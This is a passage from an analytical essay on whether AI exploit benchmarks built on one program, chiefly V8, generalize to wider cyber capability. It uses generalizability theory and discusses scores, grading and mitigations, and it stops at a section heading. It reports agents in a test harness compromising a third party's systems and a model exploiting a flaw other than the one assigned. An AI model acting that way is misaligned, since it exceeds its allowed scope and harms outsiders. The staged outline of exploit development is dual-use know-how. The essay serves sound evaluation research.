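# How far exploit benchmarks built on one software target generalize to cyber capability

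## Exploits, software targets and the claims drawn from a score

An exploit benchmark tests how well an AI model can attack software. Testers give the model a program with a known flaw, let it work for a fixed time or number of steps, and measure how far it gets towards taking over the program. Some of the hardest exploit benchmarks use only one program. The best known uses V8, the engine that runs JavaScript (the programming language of web pages) inside Google's Chrome browser, and by September 2026 a commercial model had full marks on it. People who read such a result usually care about something wider than V8, such as other programs or the danger from real attackers. Whether the result generalizes that far is a question about measurement.

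### From a flaw to an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let an outsider do something the software's makers meant to prevent. Many come from mistakes in handling memory. Security researchers group flaws by cause into vulnerability classes. A use-after-free occurs when a program keeps using memory it has already released. A type confusion occurs when a program treats one kind of data as another. A race condition occurs when the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first.

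An exploit is input or code that turns a vulnerability into a concrete gain for an attacker, such as reading a private file. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, a report from the AI company Anthropic, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out that a proof of concept, an input that merely triggers the vulnerability, shows that the vulnerability is reachable but not that anyone could use it to do harm.

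Much of the distance comes from mitigations, built-in defences that make vulnerabilities harder to exploit. Address space layout randomization, for example, moves code and data to new places in memory each time the program runs, so an attacker cannot know in advance where anything is. V8's heap sandbox isolates the memory that holds a web page's objects, so an attacker who corrupts that memory still has to get out of it before touching the rest of the program. Test results depend heavily on whether these defences are left on. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) first ran *ExploitGym*, a benchmark that covers many programs, with the main mitigations off. They then turned the mitigations on and repeated the tasks that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had solved, and the number of successful exploits fell from 157 to 45.

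Exploit benchmarks mostly use N-days, which are vulnerabilities that the software's maker already knows about and has patched, rather than zero-days, which the maker does not yet know about. N-days give testers something definite to grade against. They also remain useful to attackers, because many machines still run the old version and the patch shows where the flaw was. Testers vary in how much they tell the model about the flaw. According to *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, a tester who wants to imitate a zero-day supplies only the code, and can make the task easier by adding a description, the patch, or an input that triggers the crash. A model that exploits a flaw after seeing its patch has not shown that it could have found the flaw itself.

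Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, the V8 benchmark, divide the road from flaw to takeover into five stages:

1. The attacker reaches the faulty code, so that the program runs the lines containing the flaw.
2. The attacker triggers the flaw, and the program crashes or misbehaves where the patched version would not.
3. The attacker gains some control over memory, still inside the sandbox.
4. The attacker gets out of the sandbox and can read or change memory anywhere in the running program.
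5. The attacker takes over what the program does next. This ends in arbitrary code execution, where the attacker runs code of their choice on the target.

The controlled powers over memory in the middle stages are called primitives, and attackers combine several of them in one exploit. Brumley, writing for the security company Bugcrowd, says a security team will usually file a crash as a bug without much urgency, while a flaw with a full exploit calls for an immediate patch. Google pays $10,000 to the first person who reaches the last stage with a given V8 flaw, even one it has already patched. On V8, the last stage is control of the engine's own process, which Cheng and colleagues compare to taking over one browser tab. The attacker would still need to get from that process to the rest of the computer.

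These stages suit memory-handling flaws in a heavily defended program but suit other software less well. Lee and Brumley describe an attack on a web application as essentially a single step, in which the attacker either gets at the data or fails.

### How an AI agent takes the test

A language model on its own only produces text. It needs a scaffold to attack anything, which is software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and turns its output into actions. A model working through a scaffold is called an AI agent.

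In ExploitBench the agent works in a container, a self-contained package of software that behaves the same way on any machine. The container holds a vulnerable version of V8, its source code and the usual debugging tools. The agent also gets a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, but no example of an input that triggers it. It has six tools, which fetch the instructions, run commands, list files, read files, write files and submit an attempt for grading. Lee and Brumley allow three runs per bug and 300 turns per run, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one tool call. Wang and colleagues instead set a limit of two hours of clock time, and ran each model in a scaffold such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI.

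Grading is automatic. For the memory stages, the ExploitBench grader places random values in memory and checks whether the submitted exploit can read or change them. The values and their locations change each round, so an agent that copies an address from an earlier run gets no credit. Wang and colleagues use a secret string, called a flag, that the agent can read only by running code with privileges it should not have. A second AI agent then checks the record of the attempt to confirm that the first used the assigned flaw rather than an easier one nearby.

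Testers often switch off the safety filters that a model's maker applies for ordinary customers, to measure what the model can do without them. The score may therefore describe a version of the model that most customers cannot use. The container is also meant to protect systems outside the test, but it has not always done so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that agents running ExploitGym compromised a third party's systems. For later tests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) specifies a version of ExploitGym that stays offline throughout.

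### One target or many

The target is the program or system that the agent has to attack, and in a single-target benchmark every task has the same target. ExploitBench consists of 41 N-days in V8. OpenAI built a smaller test of the same kind from 20 high-severity V8 vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) covers 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. It only requires agents to trigger the flaws, which they did in more than half the cases. KEX-bench, the benchmark in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), is a borderline case because it has two targets, the Linux and Windows kernels, with 20 known flaws in each. It tests primitives rather than complete attacks.

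Other benchmarks draw their tasks from several software targets. ExploitGym began with 898 tasks from V8, the Linux kernel and 161 other software projects. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), which tests bug hunting, has 344 tasks from V8, the Linux kernel and SpiderMonkey, a second JavaScript engine.

There are decent reasons to build a benchmark on one program. V8 runs in Chrome, Edge and much server and desktop software, so its flaws matter, and its defences make it hard to attack. Detailed grading also takes a lot of work to build. Lee and Brumley wrote roughly 1,000 lines of checking code into V8's test program, and they acknowledge that their proof of code execution depends on facts about V8, so another engine would need its own. ExploitGym's flag works on almost any target but registers only complete success. A team that wants to see where an agent gets stuck therefore has good reason to pick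 one program, but its scores will contain no direct evidence about any other.

### Four claims from one score

Suppose a model does well on a V8 benchmark. There are four things a reader might conclude, each more ambitious than the last.

1. The model exploits these bugs. This is the claim closest to the data, and even here there is room for error. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench under a rule that gives full credit for a bug if any of five attempts ends in arbitrary code execution. OpenAI suspects that exposure to old vulnerabilities inflated the result. In one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different V8 flaw from the public record, and took over the program through that. A perfect score may therefore mean that Astra can take over 41 old versions of V8, which is slightly less than exploiting 41 particular bugs.

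2. The model exploits other bugs in the same program. OpenAI's 20 newer vulnerabilities test this, since all of them became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, Astra scores 39.0% on them. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 5.5%, after 78.5% on the original 41. Part of the fall may be down to scoring: the original test gives partial credit for intermediate stages, whereas OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of arbitrary code execution. The two models also kept their order. But anyone who took 78.5% as Sol's chance of exploiting next month's V8 bug would have been far out.

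3. The model exploits software in general. Brumley comes close to this in his post for Bugcrowd, which builds training environments for AI developers. He grants that ExploitBench does not measure easier targets, and then infers that public models can probably already exploit less hardened software in full. The inference works if difficulty is a single scale with V8 near the top. It is weaker if different programs call for different skills, and *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* makes that case for kernels, where an attacker has to work out hidden internal state that web and ordinary-program benchmarks do not test. Cheng and colleagues make a broader claim than Brumley, that Mythos Preview can build complete exploits for the world's most widely used software. They had several benchmarks and some zero-day work to go on, and they still ask for tests on more targets and more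 vulnerability classes. Direct tests on other software do not settle the matter either. OpenAI's own experts watched Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, while the outside laboratory behind Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found successes on a range of real systems but none on fully hardened ones.

4. The model makes real attackers more effective. The usual word for this is uplift: how much more an attacker achieves with the model than without it. The Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench*, a newsletter item, goes from the two benchmarks' results to a warning that frontier models may bring widespread cyberattacks within months. Lee and Brumley caution against reading their scores as a rate of successful attacks. Their test leaves out the work of turning an exploit into something usable that escapes detection, and of making it fire when the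 attacker is unsure which version the victim runs. There is a simpler gap as well. Uplift is a comparison, and a benchmark run includes no attackers working without the model.

Each claim needs evidence that the previous one does not, and the following sections test these steps in turn. They use generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. It is used to estimate how much a person's mark depends on the particular questions, examiners and occasion. The method suits exploit benchmarks because testers choose a target much as examiners choose questions, and it can be used to estimate how much the scores would have changed with a different target.

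## Stating the claim and the conditions it must hold across

A score on a V8 benchmark comes from particular models attacking particular bugs, with one set of tools and a fixed amount of time and help. Any wider claim assumes that the result would have been much the same under other conditions. In generalizability theory, the tester starts by listing those conditions. As Lee and Harris (2025) describe it in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, the investigator first decides what would count as repeating the measurement, then chooses a statistic and collects data to match.

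They add that no definition of a repetition is right for every purpose. For a V8 benchmark, a repetition could mean running the same 41 bugs again, running 41 other V8 bugs, or running 41 bugs from a different program. Each definition would give its own reliability figure, and the three figures might differ widely.

### Writing the claim down

The object of measurement is what the score is meant to describe, which for exploit benchmarks is either a model or a model together with its scaffold. A company choosing between two bug-hunting products wants to know how well each model and scaffold work together, since it will buy them as one product. A government worried about leaked model weights wants to know what the model can do across whatever scaffolds attackers might build.

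A facet is a condition of testing that could have been different. Exploit benchmarks have at least seven, and ExploitBench settles each of them in some way:

| Facet | What testers could vary | In ExploitBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | V8, nginx, the Linux kernel | V8 only |
| Vulnerability within the target | older or newer flaws in the same program | 41 N-days |
| Vulnerability class | use-after-free, type confusion, race condition | whatever mix the 41 bugs contain |
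| Scaffold | Claude Code, Codex CLI, an attacker's own | an agent with six tools |
| Mitigations | each defence on or off | V8's sandbox in place |
| Information given | code only, description, patch, crashing input | description and patch |
| Budget | hours, turns, number of attempts | three runs of 300 turns |

The universe of generalization is the full set of conditions over which a claim should hold. For example, the claim might be that model A is better than model B at getting arbitrary code execution from known memory-handling flaws in widely used C and C++ programs, with default mitigations on, given the patch, in 300 turns, through any competent scaffold. This claim fixes the mitigations, the information and the budget, but it must hold across different targets, vulnerabilities, vulnerability classes and scaffolds. Replacing "widely used C and C++ programs" with "V8" makes the claim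 much narrower, even though the benchmark and the score stay the same.

Two careful people can define the universe differently without either being wrong. In his teaching module *Generalizability Theory*, the measurement specialist Robert Brennan (1992) imagines an investigator who accepts only college instructors with a PhD in English as possible raters for a writing test, while a colleague defines the raters differently. This becomes a problem when nobody states the universe and readers each assume their own.

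### Crossed and nested, fixed and random

A benchmark that gives every model every task crosses models with tasks, meaning that it tests every combination of the two. But vulnerabilities are nested within targets, because a flaw specific to V8 can't be tested in nginx.

Vulnerability class and software target are partly linked. Use-after-free flaws occur in most large C and C++ programs. Type confusion particularly affects software such as JavaScript engines, which handle values whose type can change while the program runs. Race conditions require operations that run at the same time, so they are common in kernels and rare in simple single-threaded tools. A grid of classes against targets therefore has empty cells that more testing can't fill. If every type confusion flaw in a benchmark comes from a JavaScript engine, a model's score on those flaws can't separate its skill with type confusion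 from its skill with JavaScript engines. To separate class from target, testers have to rely on classes that occur in several targets.

A facet is fixed if the claim covers only the conditions in the test, and random if those conditions stand in for a larger set. The same data can be analyzed either way, depending on the claim. Treating a facet as random assumes that its conditions were randomly sampled. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, says this assumption is seldom if ever literally true but usually useful. It fits targets poorly, because teams pick V8 for being important and well defended. An analysis that treats targets as random therefore describes only programs that resemble the chosen ones.

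Some facets are better treated as fixed than as random. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) treats test items and prompt wordings as random. He treats temperature, which controls how varied a model's output is, as fixed because it works more like a dose than like something to sample. An exploit benchmark's budget is also like a dose, so readers will learn more from separate results at 300 and 3,000 turns than from their average. Mitigations are also better treated as fixed. ExploitGym's results with the main mitigations off and on were far apart, and their average would not describe any machine that people run.

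Leaving a facet out of the analysis altogether is a more serious problem. In Messing's simulations, 95% confidence intervals that ignored choices such as the prompt contained the true value less often as the number of items grew, because adding items narrows the interval without reducing the variation it omits.

### A model of the score

Take mitigations, information and budget as fixed, and set class aside for the moment. Write X for the score of model m on vulnerability v in target t, working through scaffold s. The score model splits X into parts:

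X = μ + M + T + V + S + MT + MV + MS + e

μ is the average over all models and conditions. M is how far this model is above or below that average across the whole universe, and μ + M is its universe score. T is how easy the target is for models in general, V is how easy the vulnerability is compared with others in the same target, and S is how much the scaffold helps models in general.

The paired letters are interactions. MT is the model's advantage on this target beyond what its general ability and the target's easiness would predict. A model whose training data contained a lot of V8 source code might have a large positive MT for V8. MV is the same kind of advantage on a single vulnerability, such as one whose published exploit the model has memorized. MS is how well the model suits the scaffold. The last term, e, covers everything else, including luck.

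The variance of each part is called a variance component. For example, σ²_M is the variance in the models' general ability, and σ²_MT is the variance from the model-by-target interaction. A G-study estimates these components from data, and a D-study uses them to predict how dependable a different test design would be.

For a ranking, T, V and S drop out as long as every model faces the same tasks through the same scaffolds. A hard target pulls every score down by the same amount and leaves the order alone. The interactions stay, since they move some models past others. This gives the generalizability coefficient, for n_t targets, n_v vulnerabilities in each target and n_s scaffolds:

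Eρ² = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MT/n_t + σ²_MV/(n_t·n_v) + σ²_MS/n_s + σ²_res/(n_t·n_v·n_s))

- σ²_M, on top and again below, is the signal: stable differences between models across the universe.
- σ²_MT/n_t is error from the choice of targets. Only more targets reduce it.
- σ²_MV/(n_t·n_v) is error from the choice of vulnerabilities. It falls with the total number of bugs, wherever they come from.
- σ²_MS/n_s is error from the choice of scaffolds. Only more scaffolds reduce it.
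- σ²_res/(n_t·n_v·n_s) is the leftover error, which falls with every additional observation.

Some models may do well on some targets only with certain scaffolds. The formula simplifies by including this three-way effect in the residual, which it divides by the number of vulnerabilities as well, even though adding vulnerabilities would not average the effect away. If the effect is large, the formula's result is too optimistic.

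The coefficient runs from 0 to 1. *What Do Digital Traces Predict?* (2026), a study of students' online reasoning, states that under the theory's assumptions it corresponds to the expected squared correlation between observed scores and universe scores. In Brennan's more intuitive interpretation, the coefficient is roughly the correlation to expect between the models' scores on the benchmark and their scores on a second one of the same size, built from fresh targets, bugs and scaffolds drawn from the same universe.

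### The ceiling on a one-target benchmark

Set n_t to 1 and let n_v grow. The vulnerability term and the residual shrink towards zero. The target term is still σ²_MT divided by 1, so it stays where it was. Even with unlimited scaffolds too, the coefficient can't get past

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MT)

Suppose σ²_M and σ²_MT are both 20, σ²_MV is 200, and the other errors are negligible. Ten V8 bugs give a coefficient of 0.33, a hundred give 0.48, and a thousand give just under the ceiling of 0.50. The last 900 tasks would therefore add little support for a claim about software in general. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, prove a matching limit for leaderboards of AI agents.

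This problem arose in school testing long before it arose in AI. Brennan works through a Californian science assessment in which students did five practical tasks, such as identifying a rock, and three raters marked each task. Differences between students had a variance of 0.298. The student-by-task interaction was larger, at 0.493, so doing well on the rock task was only a limited guide to doing well on the lake water task. With five tasks and three raters, or 15 marks per student, the coefficient was 0.73. Ten tasks with one rater would give 0.82 with only 10 marks per student. By the same figures, a test with a single task could not exceed about 0.38, however many raters marked it.

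### Why one target cannot separate general from specific skill

The ceiling would be tolerable if testers could at least work out how high it is. With one target they can't. Put V8 into the score model, leave scaffolds aside, and group the terms:

X = (μ + T) + (M + MT) + V + (MV + e)

On V8, each model has one value of M and one value of MT, and every score it gets includes their sum. Adding five points to a model's M and subtracting five from its MT would leave all its scores unchanged, so we can estimate only the sum from V8 data. With enough bugs to average out the other terms, the variance between models is σ²_M + σ²_MT.

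Say that variance comes out at 40. Ignoring other sources of error, here are two of the ways to get there:

| | Mostly general skill | Mostly V8 skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| σ²_M | 36 | 4 |
| σ²_MT | 4 | 36 |
| Variance between models on V8 | 40 | 40 |
| Coefficient for software in general | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Coefficient for V8 alone | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A ranking on V8 would carry over to another program nearly intact in the left-hand column, but would be close to useless there in the right-hand column. The V8 results are consistent with both columns and with everything in between.

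An analyst who runs the usual calculation on V8 data gets the bottom row either way, because the calculation puts the whole 40 in the numerator as if it were general ability. This makes the error too small and the coefficient too large. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, derives this result for essay tests with a single prompt and calls it "the problem of one". Every data point comes from the same single condition, so reanalyzing the data cannot reveal that condition's effect.

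More data of the same kind doesn't help either. Brennan gives the example of a testing organization that defends its essay scoring with a long list of high correlations, each between two raters marking a single prompt. The prompts differ from one analysis to the next, but every correlation includes the person-by-prompt variance in its numerator, so averaging them doesn't remove the inflation. Likewise, OpenAI's 20 newer V8 vulnerabilities are good evidence about V8, but they can't show how much of a model's skill is specific to it. Several single-target benchmarks have the same problem if different models took each one, even if each benchmark is highly reliable on its own.

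Running the same models on a second target makes it possible to estimate σ²_M and σ²_MT separately. Brennan (2003) writes universe-score variance as the expected covariance between scores on two tests drawn independently from the universe. If the models are tested on V8 and the Linux kernel, each model's M contributes to both of its scores, while each MT contributes to only one. The covariance between the two sets of scores is therefore an estimate of σ²_M, and subtracting it from the variance within a target leaves σ²_MT. The covariance would be about 36 in the table's left-hand column and about 4 in the right-hand column.

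Brennan says that the extra study can use fewer test-takers than the main one and still separate the components approximately, as long as it has at least two conditions. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, uses two essays per candidate to separate them, but warns that two tasks provide very limited evidence for estimating how much tasks vary in difficulty.

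Even when the coefficient can be estimated, the estimate may be imprecise. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies the theory to AI safety tests, crossing five models with four scaffolds and four benchmarks. The model-by-benchmark interaction accounted for about 59% of the random variance. The coefficient was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88, which rules out very little. Exploit benchmarks also tend to compare only a few models, so their intervals will probably be similarly wide.

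Where no second study exists, Brennan recommends reporting a range. For a benchmark built only on V8, the range is too wide to be useful, because σ²_M could be anything from 0 to 40 and the coefficient anything from 0 to 1. The range is more useful when a benchmark covers a few kinds of software with one program for each, such as one browser engine and one kernel. The tester might want to fix the kinds and let the programs vary, but with one program per kind, the effects of kind and program can't be separated. Brennan's made-up essay test has this structure, with two types of prompt and one prompt of each type. Treating type and prompt both as random gives a coefficient of 0.68, and treating both as fixed gives 0.92. The value he wants, 0.78, lies between them. SEC-bench Pro partly avoids this problem because it has two JavaScript engines, V8 and SpiderMonkey, but its only kernel is Linux.

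### When the claim is only about V8

None of this counts against a V8 benchmark whose users care only about V8. A browser security team choosing a model to triage V8 bugs has no use for the model's form on nginx. For that team the target is fixed, and the model-by-target term moves from error to signal:

Eρ² = (σ²_M + σ²_MT) / (σ²_M + σ²_MT + σ²_MV/n_v + σ²_MS/n_s + σ²_res/(n_v·n_s))

Narrowing the claim raises the coefficient, even though the data stay the same. In the Californian assessment, with five tasks and one rater, the coefficient is 0.70 when the tasks represent science tasks in general and 0.93 when the claim covers only those five.

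As σ²_MT grows, the coefficient for the narrow claim therefore rises while the coefficient for the broad claim falls, a consequence Brennan explains with an argument from the measurement theorist Michael Kane. If AI developers start training heavily on V8, and do so to different degrees, a V8 benchmark will distinguish their models more reliably but will be a worse guide to their capability on other targets. Readers therefore need to know which universe a high coefficient refers to.

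### Rankings and thresholds

Everything so far concerns rankings, but many uses of these benchmarks depend on a model's absolute level of performance. For example, a developer may promise extra safeguards once a model can exploit more than some share of flaws, and that promise applies regardless of whether a rival would do better.

For an absolute claim, the easiness of the conditions no longer cancels. If V8 is unusually hard, every model's score is too low as an estimate of its ability on software in general, and agreement about the order doesn't fix that. The index of dependability, Φ, counts these differences as error:

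Φ = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_Δ)

where σ²_Δ contains the four error terms from the generalizability coefficient plus σ²_T/n_t for the targets, σ²_V/(n_t·n_v) for the vulnerabilities and σ²_S/n_s for the scaffolds. If targets and scaffolds interact, so that a scaffold suits some programs better than others whatever the model, that variation belongs in σ²_Δ as well. Φ can never be higher than Eρ², and it can be much lower. Take the favourable column of the table, with 36 for general skill and 4 for the interaction, and let target difficulty have a variance of 60. For a one-target test, Eρ² is still 0.9. Φ is 36/100, or 0.36.

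A threshold changes the calculation again, because a decision is easy when scores are nowhere near the line. Brennan and Kane's version for a threshold λ is

Φ(λ) = (σ²_M + (μ − λ)²) / (σ²_M + (μ − λ)² + σ²_Δ)

With the same figures, Φ(λ) is 0.94 if the models' mean score is 30 points from the threshold, but falls back to 0.36 if the mean is exactly on it. The index describes the group, so a high value gives little assurance about any one model near the threshold.

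For a single model, the standard error in score units is more informative. In the example it is the square root of 64, or 8 points. Brennan says coefficients almost always need such figures beside them. In a blood pressure study he reworks, a single systolic reading had a standard error of about 5 millimetres of mercury in a laboratory and about 15 at home. A home reading of 125 therefore does not establish whether a person's pressure is above a cut-off of 120. A capability threshold also needs a standard error in score units, and it should include the error from the choice of target.

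With one target, that error can't be estimated either, because V8's difficulty is included in the overall average and the data contain no second target to compare it with. Outside knowledge can partly make up for this. If V8 is harder than most software, then T is negative and scores on other targets should tend to be higher, which is the core of Brumley's argument that public models can already exploit softer targets. But T covers only the effect common to all models, so a particular model with a large V8-specific advantage could still do worse on an easier program.

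### Fixed questions and similar questions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drawn a related distinction for AI tests in general. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separate benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions the benchmark could have included. They tested 22 language models on three common benchmarks. Generalized accuracy has wider confidence intervals because it must account for chance in which questions were included. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

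Here, benchmark accuracy treats the questions as fixed, and generalized accuracy treats them as random. For a V8 benchmark, benchmark accuracy covers the 41 bugs, and generalized accuracy covers other V8 bugs of the same sort. Neither covers other software, such as nginx. The word "generalized" could mislead, because a tester can compute generalized accuracy correctly, with a valid interval, and still have measured only one program. To generalize to other software, the tester has to sample targets as well as bugs and include σ²_MT in the interval.

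### Pass/fail results

The score model adds its parts together, which works well for marks out of 100. But most exploit attempts end in a pass or fail, and the probability of success must stay between 0 and 1, so the same advantage changes it less near either end. Suppose model A has the same underlying advantage over model B on every target. On a moderate target, B succeeds 50% of the time and A 88%. On a very hard one, B succeeds 1% of the time and A 7%. An analyst who subtracts percentages will see gaps of 38 and 6 points, and will report a model-by-target interaction that comes from the scale.

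A logistic mixed model avoids this by adding the effects on the log-odds scale, where p is the chance of success:

log(p/(1 − p)) = μ + M + T + V + S + MT + MV + MS

On this scale, A's edge is 2 on both targets and the false interaction disappears. "Mixed" means that the model combines a fixed average with random effects for models, targets and so on. The variances of these effects are the components needed for the G-study. Keller and colleagues recommend this family of models for AI benchmarks. They found that it gives narrower intervals than simple averages but requires more assumptions about the data. Coefficients from the two scales are not interchangeable, so anyone reporting one should state which scale they used. Lee and Harris warn that a nonlinear change to the score scale can markedly change reliability results.

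If a pass/fail test gives each model only one attempt at a bug, nobody can tell whether a model that succeeds is particularly good at that bug or got lucky. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives this as the reason to run repeated trials and record each one. ExploitBench's three runs per bug help with this. A rule that gives full credit if any of five attempts succeeds loses this information unless the tester also publishes the result of each attempt.

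Better statistics can't solve the problem of scores at the extremes. According to the AIMS Lab chapter, once a model passes every item, the items give almost no information about its ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original V8 bugs, so a second model with 100% could be much stronger or slightly weaker. Partial credit for intermediate stages helps at the low end by separating models that never reach code execution. These stages are ordered but may not be equally spaced, since escaping V8's sandbox may be a far bigger step than triggering the crash. The chapter describes a version of the logistic model with ordered cut-off points, which doesn't assume equal steps.

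Choosing a different statistical model doesn't solve the one-target problem. Bayesian software, which combines data with starting assumptions called priors, will produce a value for σ²_MT from V8 results alone. That value reflects the prior because, as Hardy and colleagues point out in their own setting, priors can't connect parts of the data that share no observations.

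## Checking what one target samples: the V8 benchmark

ExploitBench runs nine models three times each on 41 bugs, for 1,107 runs in all, but every bug is in V8 and every complete exploit has to get past the same sandbox. Lee and Brumley published enough detail for readers to work out how far the results generalize, and OpenAI later measured scores on different bugs in the same program.

### How the benchmark grades an attempt

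Lee and Brumley split the five stages from flaw to takeover into 16 capabilities: two for reaching the faulty code, three for triggering the flaw, four for control over memory inside the sandbox, five for control outside it, and two for the takeover.

The automatic grader checks whether an agent has triggered the flaw by running the agent's submission on the vulnerable and patched versions and comparing the outcomes. For the later stages, the submission has to work in all three rounds in which the grader rearranges memory. In an audit, Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that contained a fixed memory address, and none of them had earned credit. The three-round rule also denies credit to real exploits that work only some of the time.

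An agent can submit any number of times, and it keeps the credit for a capability even if later submissions don't repeat it. It can therefore earn credit for the middle stages with several separate programs, none of which is a working exploit.

The early stages are fairly easy because the agent has the patch, and many V8 patches include a test that triggers some of the bad behaviour. Lee and Brumley treat reaching the faulty code as the minimum, so the informative results are those that go further.

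### Why V8, and what depth on one target buys

Lee and Brumley wanted to know whether AI can exploit heavily audited software that billions of people use. Earlier benchmarks often used small programs, artificial entry points that feed input straight to one component, or real programs with some defences turned off. They argue that exploiting software under those conditions takes a different path from attacking a deployed browser engine, so they tested V8 in its ordinary release configuration. Google's bounty for exploits of known V8 flaws gave them outside evidence that professionals get paid for this task.

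Concentrating on one program also let them see where each model stopped. These are the numbers of bugs, out of 41, on which five of the nine models reached each stage in at least one of three runs:

| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 | 40 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 | 5 |
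| Some control over memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Some control over memory outside it | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arbitrary code execution | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, reached code execution on 18 bugs. The eight public models reached it on none, although GPT-5.5 did so on one bug when it ran in OpenAI's own coding tool. A pass/fail test would have given all eight a zero, but scoring by stage shows large differences between them, such as between GPT-5.5 and Haiku 4.5. Four of the public models rarely got beyond triggering the flaw. The other four gained some control inside the sandbox on 10 to 16 bugs each but almost never escaped it.

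Lee and Brumley say that Mythos Preview met no such barrier on the bugs where it got out of the sandbox, but that is nearly true by definition. Across all the bugs, Mythos's largest drop in success still came at the sandbox. It gained some control inside the sandbox on 35 bugs and outside it on 21. Among individual runs, 99 got as far as control inside the sandbox and 41 got outside it.

Two accounts differ slightly on who produced these numbers. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic supplied credits for its models but had no involvement in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that the company ran all the Claude models itself and passed the results and transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. Because the grading is automatic, this probably makes little difference to the scores, but anyone comparing Claude with the other models should know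 about the disagreement.

### Which bugs the models could exploit

The public models' progress depended heavily on where in V8 the flaw was. Several gained control inside the sandbox through type confusions in the code that handles WebAssembly, a compact format for running compiled programs in a browser. None did so through flaws in the just-in-time compiler, which turns JavaScript into machine code as the page runs.

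Lee and Brumley offer a plausible explanation for the gap between WebAssembly and compiler flaws. WebAssembly has a small type system, the relevant code is in one place, and V8's documentation covers much of how to get from the flaw to control over memory. To exploit a compiler flaw, an attacker has to follow several rounds of optimization and predict when V8 will compile a given function. But some of the gap at the triggering stage comes from the grading. The automatic checks look for crashes and memory errors, so they can miss compiler flaws, which often make V8 produce wrong code without crashing.

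The pattern mostly disappeared for Mythos Preview. Its 18 successes were on six WebAssembly type confusions, three flaws in the compiler group and nine from a group of older bugs. Lee and Brumley conclude that bug class matters much less once a model can reliably escape the sandbox.

There is little evidence for this. "Older" describes a bug's age rather than its class, so only nine of the 18 successes bear directly on the question. Calculating a success rate for each class would also require the number of bugs in that class that Mythos failed to exploit. Lee and Brumley plot progress by part of the engine, but their run counts imply only about four bugs in the JavaScript group, and nearly a third of the runs are in a group labelled "Other". Their bug classes also mix the cause of a flaw, such as type confusion, with the part of V8 that contains it, so a reader can't tell from these results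 whether the weaker models were good at type confusion or good at WebAssembly.

If the pattern is real, the mix of bugs affects how far apart the models look. With the sandbox on in both cases, a V8 benchmark made up of WebAssembly flaws would have put the public models closer to Mythos at the middle stages, and one made up of compiler flaws would have put them further away.

The models' ranking can reverse on individual bugs. Cheng and colleagues describe an exploit that Mythos built for the flaw CVE-2023-6702. Public exploits for this flaw worked only some of the time, but Mythos's worked almost every time, using a plan that Lee had once discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex. OpenAI assigned GPT-6 Astra the same flaw in one task, but Astra got in through a different flaw. Astra may have exploited the assigned one in another attempt. Still, despite its perfect score,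 it had trouble with a bug that Mythos, an earlier model, handled very well. The model-by-vulnerability term in the score model describes this kind of variation.

### How often repeated runs agreed

The 18 bugs are those on which Mythos Preview succeeded in at least one of three runs. On the median bug, it succeeded in two of the three, and on one WebAssembly flaw it succeeded in all three. Across all the models, if any run on a bug gained control inside the sandbox, about 60–80% of the runs on that bug did.

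These figures put limits on Mythos's average success rate per run. If the median over 18 bugs is two successes, and at least one bug has three, then between 29 and 44 of the 123 runs succeeded, or 24% to 36%. The best-of-three score is higher, at 18 of 41 bugs, or 44%. Adding attempts can only raise a best-of score or leave it unchanged, and when Cheng and colleagues include the three runs per bug in which the software guided the model along the way, the total rises to 21 bugs, or 51%.

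Best-of-three also hides differences in reliability. Imagine two models:

- Model A always succeeds on half the bugs and never on the rest. It averages 50%, and its best-of-three score is also 50%.
- Model B has a 20% chance on every bug, in every run. It averages 20%, but its chance of at least one success in three runs is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%.

The two look almost identical on a best-of-three leaderboard. With five attempts, B gets 67% and overtakes A.

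Mythos was somewhere between the two. If it had the same 30% chance of success on every bug, we would expect it to fail all three runs on about 14 of the 41 bugs. It failed all three on 23, so some bugs were consistently harder for it than others.

Whether the average or the best-of score is more useful depends on the consequences of a failed run. Lee and Brumley chose best-of-three because they wanted to know whether a model can exploit a bug at all. That score suits an attacker who can practise on a private copy of V8 until an exploit works, at an average of about $204 a run for Mythos. The average is more useful to a security team that wants to estimate what one run will produce.

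### The interval around 18 out of 41

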